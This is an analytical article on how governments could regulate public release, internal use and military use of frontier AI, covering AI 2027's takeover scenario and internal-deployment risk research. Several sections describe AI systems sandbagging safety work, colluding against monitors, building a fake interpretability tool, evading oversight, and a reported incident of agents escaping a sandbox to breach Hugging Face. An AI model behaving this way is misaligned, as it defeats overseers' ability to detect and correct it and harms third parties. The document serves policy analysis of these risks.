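# Public release, internal use and military use of AI under state control

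## Which uses of AI can a government slow separately?

Several groups can use an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) model. The developer's own staff can use it to write code and run experiments, a few outside firms may get it under contract, intelligence agencies and armed forces may run it on closed networks, and the public may use it through a chatbot or an app. Governments have begun to claim a say over such models, and a rule that covers one of these uses need not cover the others. A state could halt the sale of AI products to the public while it and the developer went on using the same models. Researchers who study AI risk disagree about whether that would make the world safer.

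*Public release* means that a developer makes a model available to anyone who signs up or pays, or publishes its weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with the hardware run the model independently. In a *limited release*, only chosen outside partners get the model. *Government use* covers use by civilian agencies, intelligence services and armed forces. Researchers call *internal use* "internal deployment", which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. The internal use that most concerns Stix and colleagues is research on the next model by *AI agents*, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a code editor.

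### One model from training to release

Claude Mythos Preview, a language model from the American company Anthropic, is a good case because its *System Card* (2026) gives dates and reasons for most of the steps. During training, only Anthropic had the model. Its engineers saved versions along the way, including a "helpful only" version with no safeguards. At this stage a model interacts with training tasks and test environments, and outsiders can observe it only if the company lets them.

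Early results worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a model widely. It wanted some assurance that the model would not damage its internal systems. Internal use began on February 24, 2026. The forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reproduces a passage in which Anthropic writes that it came to use the model broadly, often with more permissions and less frequent human involvement than it had allowed earlier models. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviours emerged only after the review, in internal use that Anthropic was monitoring.

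Stix and colleagues suggest that a model at this stage could have access to the company's computing clusters, its code and research secrets, the mechanisms that oversee the model, and the weights and training of the model's successors. They infer this from what the work would require, since no public evidence shows which permissions companies actually grant. The model's users may be the whole staff, selected teams or a handful of executives, and may also include other AI systems.

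Outsiders mostly need a developer's consent to observe how it uses AI internally. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to their most capable internal models. They also supplied the models' raw chains of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem) and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. This exercise was a pilot, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second for August to October 2026. Such exercises give outsiders some view of internal use, but only at intervals and only at the companies that take part.

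Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a limited release on April 7, six weeks after internal use began. It had found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, so it offered access only to organisations that maintain important software infrastructure, and only for cybersecurity. Anthropic made this decision itself and notes that its safety policy did not require it. Its partners can run the model on their software and judge the results, and external testers, some of them government organisations, had also examined it. Everyone else has to rely on what Anthropic publishes.

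Government use followed a separate route. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports from early June that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, was using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks. On a closed network, the users are officials and contractors with clearance, and the model may handle secret data or, as in this case, another state's computer systems. The public learns about such use from the press. Anthropic had tried to keep some say over government use through contract terms that ruled out mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon reportedly objected.

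Mythos Preview was not released to the public. The public instead got Fable 5, a public-access version of the later Mythos 5. A public model can affect any system its users connect it to, and there may be many of these, but outside researchers, competitors and journalists can test it. Stix and colleagues also expect developers to put more effort into the safety of a product that customers see, because reputation and sales depend on it.

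These stages overlap. A company can keep using a model internally after releasing it to customers, and an agency may receive a model before commercial partners do. A company may also never share a model outside its own walls. Stix and colleagues interpret Safe Superintelligence's mission to mean that the company, whose only declared product is an AI system far beyond human ability, would very likely keep every earlier system in-house.

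### The internal-public gap

The internal-public gap is how far a developer's best internal model is ahead of the best model the public can use. It can be measured in time, as the delay between the day staff start using a model and the day the public can use one as good, or in capability, as the difference between the scores of the best internal and public models on the same test on the same day.

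The two measures can move apart. Suppose that capability rises at a steady rate *r* and that the delay is *d* months. The capability gap is then

*gap = r × d*.

If models gain 2 points a month on some test and the public waits 3 months, the inside is 6 points ahead. If research speeds up to 4 points a month, the inside is 12 points ahead, although nobody has postponed a release. A ban on public release removes the limit on *d*, and the gap then grows for as long as internal work goes on. (The numbers are only illustrative, and real progress is less even.)

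There is little evidence on how long companies delay releases. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and it finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 but made it public only in early 2024. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, about six months before ChatGPT appeared. Stix and colleagues collected these cases from company statements and press interviews, and they present them as limited evidence. The cases show that long delays happen, but not that delays are growing. A long delay is not necessarily a sign of secrecy, since OpenAI held back Voice Engine partly to work on safeguards. Outsiders usually learn the length of a delay only after the release, and they cannot measure the capability gap without the kind of access that METR had.

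### Forms of state control, from weakest to strongest

State control here means any arrangement in which a government decides who may build or use a model. The Cairo Review places seizure of a company at the extreme end of a continuum, and argues that the more precise questions are who holds the model, who may release it and who controls access to it. The ranking below orders measures by how much of the decision the state takes from the developer, which is a poor guide to how much each measure affects internal use.

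**Voluntary review before release.** *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, directs agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA then determines which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it creates no mandatory licence.

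The 30-day window runs up to a release, so the developer's staff can use the model for months before it opens. If the developer never plans a release, the window never opens. Developers may ask officials to assess a model still under development. The government then learns about the model earlier, but nobody has to pause work. The order also directs officials to ease access to covered models, where appropriate, for federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals. It can therefore delay a release by a month while speeding up government use.

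**Control over who gets access.** The June order also lets developers choose their trusted partners together with the government, again by agreement. In a firmer version, officials would decide who qualifies, require developers to check users' identities, or forbid developers to publish weights. The government's temporary restriction on Fable 5 in June was also a control of this kind. All of these measures limit access for people outside the company. The Cairo Review also includes government access to training runs at this level of control. That would extend to the company's internal work, but giving officials access is different from limiting what researchers may do.

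**Export controls** govern what crosses a border, whether chips or access to a model. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) describes a January 2026 licensing rule that allows sales of certain AI chips to China case by case and directs a share of the proceeds to the US government. A government can slow a foreign developer's internal research by withholding chips, but a domestic developer keeps its hardware and staff and at most loses foreign customers.

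**Compulsory orders.** The main American power is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence. According to the Cairo Review, President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) used it to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results and information about large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Of the measures so far, Biden's order reached furthest into developers' internal work, because officials could learn of a cluster before any product existed, but it only required reporting and did not restrict use.

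The Act also lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers' orders. A developer short of computing power would then have to serve the armed forces first and find the capacity somewhere, most obviously by taking it from public products. The priority order would not require the company to take it from its own researchers.

### Public stakes in AI companies

Part ownership usually ranks just below full nationalization, and in 2026 very different politicians proposed it. On June 5 President Trump said that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which he called "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). In July *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was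 suggesting five percent for the leading companies. The government already owns stakes in 41 private businesses, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a think tank, cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The largest is about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel.

A stake of five or ten percent gives the holder a share of the company's value and a small minority of the votes, but no say in which model researchers use or whether an agency may run it on a closed network. A government can also have a say in a company's decisions without owning such a stake. A "golden share", such as the one the administration negotiated at U.S. Steel in 2025, typically gives its holder a veto over specified decisions, however little of the company the holder owns. The Cairo Review argues that the Chinese state steers private AI firms through model registration, procurement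 and the allocation of computing power, and has little need to own them.

Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal comes much closer to control. His bill, introduced on June 18 and summarised by his office in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, would take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax. A commission of seven would vote the shares. In an op-ed, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders adds equal representation on each company's board, so that the government could block harmful decisions. He wants the public to be able to slow AI down, and a determined commission might well use its votes against internal research.

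It would have to choose to, however, and two features of the bill favour a focus on sales. According to the bill summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax applies to companies with at least $200 million a year in AI-related receipts, so a developer with no customers would not be taxed, however capable its internal models were. The fund would also pay out five percent of its value each year, about $350 billion on the sponsors' estimate of $7 trillion, and the commission's mandate includes financial solvency as well as public safety. These obligations would give the owner a reason to keep public products on the market.

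Under **full nationalization**, the government owns or directs the developer, so it has authority over every use of the AI. It could stop or expand even internal research. Stix and colleagues do not analyse this case, but they note that many of their concerns about internal deployment would remain if companies merged with government projects. The Cairo Review judges that the United States is not close to formal nationalization. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures", which the Review interprets as an early sign of contingency planning for superintelligence.

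The table shows which uses each form of control affects by default, before officials decide to extend it. "Yes" means the measure changes who may use a model, or when. Four of the six forms affect release, and only full nationalization puts a domestic developer's internal use under the government's authority.

| Form of control | Training and internal use | Limited release | Government use | Public release |
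|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review before release | No | Yes, up to 30 days' early access for the government | Yes, brings it forward | Yes, where it follows limited release |
| Control over who gets access | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Export controls | No at home; abroad, through chips | Yes, for foreign partners | No | Yes, for foreign users |
| Compulsory orders | Reporting only | Only if government orders take up capacity | Yes, if the order gives it priority | Only if government orders take up capacity |
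| Part ownership | No | No | No | No |
| Full nationalization | Yes, to slow or to expand | Yes | Yes, to slow or to expand | Yes |

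## How do takeover scenarios get from internal use to loss of control?

A *takeover scenario* is a step-by-step written account of how AI systems, or a few people who control them, could seize power. One of the most detailed is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025). Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind it. In October 2027 the story splits into a "race" ending, in which AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030, and a "slowdown" ending, in which people keep control. Which ending occurs depends on what OpenBrain does with a model that the public has never used.

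### What OpenBrain keeps and what it releases

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain trains its models mainly to speed up AI research. The scenario tracks the effect with a "progress multiplier". At a multiplier of 1.5, a week of work with AI help produces as much progress on algorithms as a week and a half without it. *AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, and the multiplier applies only to the algorithmic half. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress about five times as fast (the average of 10 and 1 is 5.5).

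At first OpenBrain gives the public nearly everything it has. It releases Agent-1 in early 2026, once competitors have matched its older public model, and a cheaper version late in the year. This changes in January 2027 with Agent-2, which triples the pace of algorithmic progress. The safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. OpenBrain cites this danger as its reason for withholding the model, though it also wants to concentrate on internal research. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 for a similar reason, but it announced the model and gave outside partners access, while OpenBrain tells almost nobody about Agent-2.

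In March 2027, copies of Agent-2 help create Agent-3, a better coder than any human. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 and keeps it in-house too. Since no outsiders will use it, the safety team worries less about misuse and more about whether the model is *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. The team cannot tell whether it is. Agent-3 fabricates data less often as training goes on, but it could have become either more honest or better at lying. By June, most of the human staff can no longer contribute anything useful.

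In July, competitors release models close to what OpenBrain had in January, and OpenBrain responds with Agent-3-mini, which is weaker than Agent-3 and ten times cheaper. External evaluators get a week to test Agent-3-mini before its release. By then, Agent-3 has been doing the company's research for four months. At June's speed, four months brings about as much progress as twenty months at the ordinary pace, so the gap between internal and public models is already large before Agent-4 arrives in September.

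The table follows the story through the race ending.

| Date in the story | Best internal model | Progress multiplier | OpenBrain's best public model | The US government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Agent-1 | Has the company's assurance that the model will refuse malicious requests |
| January–February 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Agent-1 | A few dozen officials know the full capabilities; the president decides against nationalization |
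| March–June 2027 | Agent-3 | 4, rising to 10 | Agent-1 | The president has seen an early version by May |
| July–August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 by August | Agent-3-mini | Draws up plans to give rivals' data centres to OpenBrain |
| September–October 2027 | Agent-4 | About 50 | Agent-3-mini | Sets up a joint oversight committee after a leak |
| November–December 2027 | Agent-5 | Not given | Agent-3-mini, then products that Agent-5 designs | Senior officials consult Agent-5 directly |
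| Mid-2028 | Agent-5 | Not given | Agent-5 | Almost always accepts Agent-5's recommendations |

In the story, OpenBrain briefs the National Security Council and the Department of Defense in February 2027 on what its Agent-2 model can do, because the executive branch is the only body that could still stop the company. Someone suggests nationalization, but the president's advisers, who come from the tech industry, argue that it would ruin what makes the company valuable. The president settles for stricter security terms in OpenBrain's defence contract. After Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, military and intelligence personnel join the company's security team.

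The security measures protect the model from theft but don't restrict its use inside the company. One of them, new security clearances, also weakens internal criticism by pushing out some employees who sympathise with AI safety, for fear that they might become whistleblowers. Foreign governments know even less about what happens inside the company. OpenBrain had promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it counted only external deployment, so the British government learns nothing about models that are used only internally.

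### How Agent-4 builds Agent-5

Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about fifty times human speed and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. The training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks. A small part rewards honesty, but outside a few areas where the company can check the answers, the training cannot distinguish honest claims from claims that only look honest. Agent-4 ends up with a strong drive to continue AI research and gain influence, and it treats OpenBrain's rules as constraints to work around.

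In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 does most of its assigned work well instead of trying to escape, because a model that seems well-behaved can expect more responsibility, including the job of designing its successor. But it deliberately underperforms on the small part of safety research that might expose it and on capabilities research that would lead OpenBrain to replace it. *AI 2027* treats an escape as possible but not the most likely course, since people would eventually notice it.

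OpenBrain's monitoring picks up signs of this. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety tasks, as if the noise had disrupted deliberate sabotage. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also suggest that it is thinking about deception and takeover during unrelated work. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and return to Agent-3. Company leaders hesitate because each piece of evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent, the leading Chinese developer, is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue internal use, and some retraining makes the warning signs disappear without fixing the problem.

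In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain asks Agent-4 to design a successor that follows the company's written rules. Agent-4 instead designs Agent-5 to gather power and keep the world safe for Agent-4. The scenario's notes explain that this is hard to catch because research on giving a model one set of goals looks much like research on giving it another, so Agent-4 can do most of the work openly. For the rest, it gives needlessly confusing explanations to about ten human specialists. OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 in November and assigns the older models to monitor it, but Agent-2 and Agent-3 are too weak to follow what it does, and Agent-4 colludes with it. Agent-5 also builds a fake tool for reading its own thoughts, which works in every test and then falsely reports that those thoughts are harmless.

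The loss of control in AI 2027 depends heavily on a technical guess that models will stop reasoning in text people can read. In the scenario, earlier models write out their reasoning as text, but models from Agent-3 onward reason in strings of numbers that people cannot read. AI 2027 acknowledges that misalignment will be much easier to notice, and the outlook better, if the first models to automate AI research still think in mostly faithful English. Readable text helps only if it reflects what the model is actually doing. In early 2026, four American developers could still give METR their models' reasoning as text, so the change had not happened by then, though the scenario places it in spring 2027.

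### Military use and the point of no return

The military gets involved in the story well before Agent-4. In late 2026 the Department of Defense expands its contracts with OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research, though procurement rules slow the process. In February 2027 officials see Agent-2 as a critical advantage in cyberwarfare, since thousands of copies can look for weaknesses in parallel. By August the president is asking whether it is safe to connect such systems to military command and control. The military has tried older models for data analysis and surveillance but has not connected the latest ones.

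In *AI 2027*, cabinet members and military leaders get direct access to Agent-5 in December 2027, with separate copies on secure networks for classified work. Most people with access talk to it for hours every day. The scenario calls this, in retrospect, "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future. The officials who would have to decide to shut Agent-5 down now trust it, even though it has not been released to the public and does not command any weapons.

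Full military use follows in 2028. Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, and commanders agree to take humans out of the loop despite their discomfort. The public also gets access to Agent-5 that year. The American and Chinese AI systems eventually negotiate a sham peace, and the joint successor they design kills most of humanity with biological weapons.

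In AI 2027, military use comes too late to cause the loss of control, but it makes that loss permanent. Agent-5 avoids an open coup in December 2027 because people could probably still switch it off. The robots, factories and weapons built over the next two years remove that possibility.

### What changes when the state directs the project

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the same committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain first cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, so they have to message one another in English. It also brings in several dozen outside researchers. They ask isolated earlier versions of the model the same questions, get contradictory answers and work out that Agent-4 has been hiding its results. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, a model that reasons in readable English and has a multiplier of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4.

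After this decision, in November 2027 of the scenario, the president worries that the American lead over China is shrinking and uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the advanced AI projects of five other American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent. The scenario describes this as "soft nationalization" because the heads of the other companies agree to it in return for a place in the project. Five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president, then oversee the work, and consumers have no access to the strongest models.

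The merged project keeps speeding up. Its multiplier rises from 20 in November to 200 in February 2028, and by April it has an AI system vastly better than the best humans in every field. The president also chooses to race China for military and economic dominance. Internal use slows only once in this ending, when the committee turns against one model, and it speeds up again under state direction. The outcome is better because researchers can read what the new models are thinking, and because many more researchers are looking. A government could demand both without taking ownership.

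State direction also creates the danger that some members of the new leadership could take over the world by secretly making the AI systems loyal to themselves. They fantasise about doing this but hold back, mostly because they fear that their allies or the AI systems would betray them and because such loyalties are hard to hide in a model with readable thoughts. The committee later lets every member see the logs of everyone else's conversations with the models.

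The slowdown ending is weak evidence that state control works, because it was written to show what would most likely leave humans in control from the same starting point. AI 2027 does not recommend it as a plan. The scenario also includes another state-directed project, which goes badly. China begins to nationalize its AI research in mid-2026 and gathers its best researchers and much of its computing power around DeepCent. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned but cannot slow down without falling further behind. The Communist Party orders it to adopt a quick fix that seems workable to everyone present.

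Some analysts have considered more complete state control than either ending describes. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines a single American project under direct government control. It cites a 2024 report in which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build human-level AI.

### Two routes that need no particular plot

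Stix and colleagues describe two ways in which internal use could lead to disaster. In the first, humans lose oversight of *automated AI research*, in which AI agents design, train and test later AI models. In the second, a small group of people uses the resulting AI systems to gain power that nobody can check. Neither requires a race with China, a stolen model or a leaked memo.

The first route starts with speed. Stix and colleagues measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, or how much less computing power a developer needs to reach the same performance. If efficiency grows by a factor *k* each year, then after *t* years it is

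*E(t) = E₀ × kᵗ*.

In one example, the annual growth factor *k* is currently about 3, and AI help is assumed to raise it to 9. The company would then make what is now a year's progress in six months, since 9 to the power of one half is 3. This is described as tripling the rate of progress, but in the terms of *AI 2027* it is a multiplier of only 2. A multiplier of 3, like Agent-2's, would raise *k* to 27 and cut the time to four months. Even the smaller speedup would halve the time safety staff have to examine each generation of models. A developer also has reason to use every better model for research immediately, which leaves even less time for checking.

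Speed becomes much more dangerous if some of the models are *scheming*, meaning they covertly pursue misaligned goals while appearing cooperative. Stix and colleagues imagine a developer telling an AI system to improve AI research. The system first cuts training costs to a third, so the developer gives it more computing power and independence. It then runs into ethics reviews, legal questions and people who want to change its instructions. Each time it quietly gets around an obstacle, its results improve and training reinforces the behaviour. Seeking resources and avoiding oversight eventually become habits. By the time anyone objects, copies of the system may be running across the company and its partners.

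This account is weakest in its move from getting around a rule to pursuing power consistently and in secret. Stix and colleagues cite experiments in which models schemed, but they call this behaviour incompetent and note that it appeared in controlled settings. Their argument for expecting worse is theoretical: money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any long project, so a system trained to complete long projects may learn to seek them.

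The second route would remain even if researchers solved misalignment. A company whose AI systems improve through better software needs no conspicuous new data centres, so outsiders might not notice a sudden advance. Stix and colleagues imagine an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to such a system. They could use it for persuasion, intelligence analysis or cyber operations without the many accomplices they would once have needed. A traditional coup can fail when soldiers or officials refuse to take part, but AI systems that obey the conspirators would remove much of this protection. Power might also shift without a plot if a government came to depend on one company's AI for its most important decisions.

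On the first route, state control could bring in inspectors and safety staff, or it could add pressure to go faster, as both governments do in *AI 2027*. On the second route, nationalization mainly changes who is in the small group. Officials may be more accountable than executives, but they also command police and soldiers, and secrecy rules could hide the project from legislatures and courts.

### Harm before release

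In January 2025, three months before *AI 2027* appeared, METR made the practical case against relying on tests before release. Its post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that AI agents in internal use could try to sabotage research, copy their weights to outside computers, or win human supporters by persuasion or coercion. Some of this could happen during training, and a test shortly before release comes too late to catch any of it. METR compares AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where safety rules apply to the laboratory long before anyone uses a product. It adds that a company developing such models in secret exposes the public to a risk without the public's knowledge or consent.

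Earlier testing helps only to some extent, since the most concerning behaviours of Mythos Preview emerged after Anthropic's 24-hour review. This is partly why it makes sense to examine how a company uses all its models over time. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced periodic assessments of each company as a whole, and a pilot with four developers followed in early 2026.

According to an OpenAI disclosure reported by Fortune (2026), two of the company's models broke out of a closed environment during an internal test in July 2026, reached the open internet and breached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable, unreleased research system. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200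 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

OpenAI was slow to recognise that its own agents were probably responsible for the attack. Its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to July 11–13 and the discovery to July 20, four days after Hugging Face had made the breach public. A ban on selling the models would not have prevented the attack, because the agents were taking part in OpenAI's own cybersecurity evaluation. The test itself caused the harm, which is a more serious problem than METR's complaint that tests come too late.

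The agents did not attempt a takeover. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. This looks more like an extreme way of chasing a good score than like the patient deception of Agent-4, which would have avoided anything so noticeable. The incident supports two smaller parts of the scenarios: large numbers of agents can coordinate when their developer believes they are isolated, and a leading developer can overlook this for days. It provides no evidence that agents hold lasting hidden goals, that they can shape a successor, or that people would be unable to stop them once they noticed.

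### The objection that every step is uncertain

A takeover scenario like *AI 2027* requires six steps to happen in turn. AI systems must automate most AI research, the leading model must be misaligned, its overseers must miss this or fail to prove it, and the company must keep using the model. The model must then build a successor that serves its own goals, and the successor must gain enough power to resist a shutdown. If each step had a 70 percent chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario would have about a 12 percent chance (0.7⁶). These figures are only illustrative, but they show how a scenario can be plausible at every step and still be unlikely overall. Adding detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as described.

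Kokotajlo and colleagues accept much of this. They call accurate prediction in this area an "impossible task" and present the plot as one of many possible futures. They extrapolate measured trends for 2025 and 2026, but think events in 2027 could move up to about five times slower or faster than they describe. At publication, 2027 was their single most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In July 2025 they pushed their median for a superhuman coder back another year and a half.

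The writers defend concrete stories as useful even when they turn out wrong. Armies rehearse a war over Taiwan without knowing how it would go, and writing a full account makes people notice questions they could skip in a general warning. Other people can also check specific claims years later. The writers drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and offered prizes for competing scenarios.

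This answers the charge that such stories are useless, but it does not make the conclusion likely. A better reply to the arithmetic is that the danger does not depend on the exact plot. Without the robot economy, the sham treaty or the theft by China, a misaligned model doing most of a company's research would still be a serious problem. Some of the choices in AI 2027 also make the story less dire than it might have been. Agent-4 is caught, for instance, although AI 2027 considers it very plausible that such a model would not be, and Agent-5 needs no more persuasive power than an ordinary corporate lobbyist has. The danger depends most on the misalignment and the failure to detect it, and the evidence so far on both comes mostly from experiments and much weaker models.

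In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the 2025 scenario, applied the same method to policy in a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Lawfare calls this "scenario scrutiny", which means testing a proposal by writing out in detail how it might work in practice. In the new scenario, the United States and China become highly transparent about their AI research to prevent a race. According to Axios, the plan would also slow research and spread power across more companies and countries, whereas in the 2025 scenario's slowdown ending the government closes five companies' projects to strengthen one.

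## Does delaying public release lower the risk or move it?

Under many safety policies, the developer tests a finished model and withholds it from the public until it passes. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post on the AI Futures Project's secondary blog, argues that such a delay may do more harm than good if the developer keeps using the model in the meantime. The writer published the post quickly and warns that the conclusion could easily change. *AI Futures Research Notes*, an entry in Reletter's newsletter directory, lists the blog's authors as Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who both worked on *AI 2027*.

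### The case for a small gap

The post reduces an AI takeover to two steps. First, a company's staff use a model that can do AI research on its own, and the model helps build a more capable successor. Then the company releases the successor to the public. If the successor wants to take over and can, it does so at this point. Otherwise, the company uses it for research, and the steps repeat.

In the post's account, the catastrophe follows a release, but a check before release may not prevent it because the successor's goals depend on the model that built it. A misaligned model that runs a company's research can build a misaligned successor, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*, and a model loyal to a few executives can build one with the same loyalty. By the time of the check, the successor already has these goals and may be capable enough to pass anyway.

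A little arithmetic shows what the argument depends on. Let *p* be the chance that internal research produces a model that is able and inclined to take over, and *q* the chance that a check before release catches the model and people then manage to contain it. The remaining risk is

*risk = p × (1 − q)*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 10 percent and *q* is 20 percent. The check then cuts the risk from 10 percent to 8. But the delay may also raise *p*, because internal research goes on longer with fewer people watching. If *p* rises above 12.5 percent, the risk is higher than with no check and no delay. According to the post, *q* will probably be small for such capable models.

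The writer also expects a wide gap between internal and public models to leave society worse prepared. Public release lets people see what AI can do while they still have time to respond, and it gives many people access to strong models, so no single company or government has them alone. It could also help directly, by providing tools for better reasoning and coordination and models that outside safety researchers can study and use. A limited release keeps some of these benefits, but the writer guesses it loses most of them.

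The post therefore recommends against delaying public release without also slowing development and internal use. A footnote adds that once models can automate nearly all AI research, companies would ideally release each one to the public before using it for their own research, so that it is used in lower-stakes settings first. A model too dangerous for either use might also be too dangerous to train.

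The claim about inherited goals does not yet fully apply. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised METR's view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. While that remains true, people largely decide what the next model is like, and the case for releasing a model such as Claude Mythos Preview depends mostly on how the public would benefit.

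The post assumes that a model needs less ability to take over once the public is using it, but a reader guesses in a comment that a takeover from internal use is much more likely. If the reader is right, a check before release might never take place, and early limits on internal use would matter even more.

### How large the gap has been

Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, and the public still could not use it four months after internal use began. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues describe weeks or months of internal use before a possible release as normal practice. OpenAI kept GPT-4 internal for longer, six months, but GPT-4 could do very little AI research by itself, so the delay gave the company much less of an advantage than the same delay would today.

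According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, a more recent 11-week study of Anthropic by METR described three unreleased models that finished training in July, in August–September and in September–October 2026. The oldest had therefore gone at least three months without a release when METR published its findings on November 5. That delay doesn't exactly measure the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models, because the public models were improving too, and one may have caught up with the July model.

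In the same study, employees who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, the model behind the public Fable 5. These figures come from informal polls and interviews and probably overstate the effect. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising only 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Even so, the reported doubling suggests that the best tools for AI research are well ahead of anything the public has.

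OpenAI has published a more technical measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, reports how well its models predict text they have not seen before. Perplexity is low when a model gives high probability to each word or word fragment that comes next. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the figures as showing a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. It also notes that the measure covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, so it misses at least half of the picture. The figures show that the internal model is ahead, but they can't be converted into a lead in months.

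Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. She drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who gave no figure for the difference.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty clearly addressed whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Ten of them expected companies to keep such models internal, and four expected public release. The other six thought it would depend on the company or on government action, or expected something in between, such as the sale of weaker versions.

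Those who expected secrecy mostly thought that a company would not want to help its competitors, a reason that came up in 12 interviews. Another reason, raised in ten interviews, was that computing power used to serve customers is unavailable for research. The need for revenue and investment, a reason for public release, also came up in ten interviews. One startup founder argued that developers have to raise billions of dollars every year and can't do it without showing growth. This need would matter less under nationalization, since a state can pay for research without selling anything.

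In seven interviews, researchers suggested that the government might step in to stop companies from keeping such models to themselves. Some measures they had in mind, such as mandatory access for government agencies, would give the models to officials but not to the public. Field and colleagues note that participants who called a model "internal" did not necessarily mean that government agencies would lack access.

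The sample was small and not random. The team invited 182 people, and one in seven agreed. The team also used Anthropic's Claude to sort the transcripts by position. The study is more useful for the reasons researchers gave than for its percentages.

### What people outside cannot see

Events since the post appeared give some support to its claim that a wide gap leaves society uninformed. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders got this second opinion in November, almost four months later.

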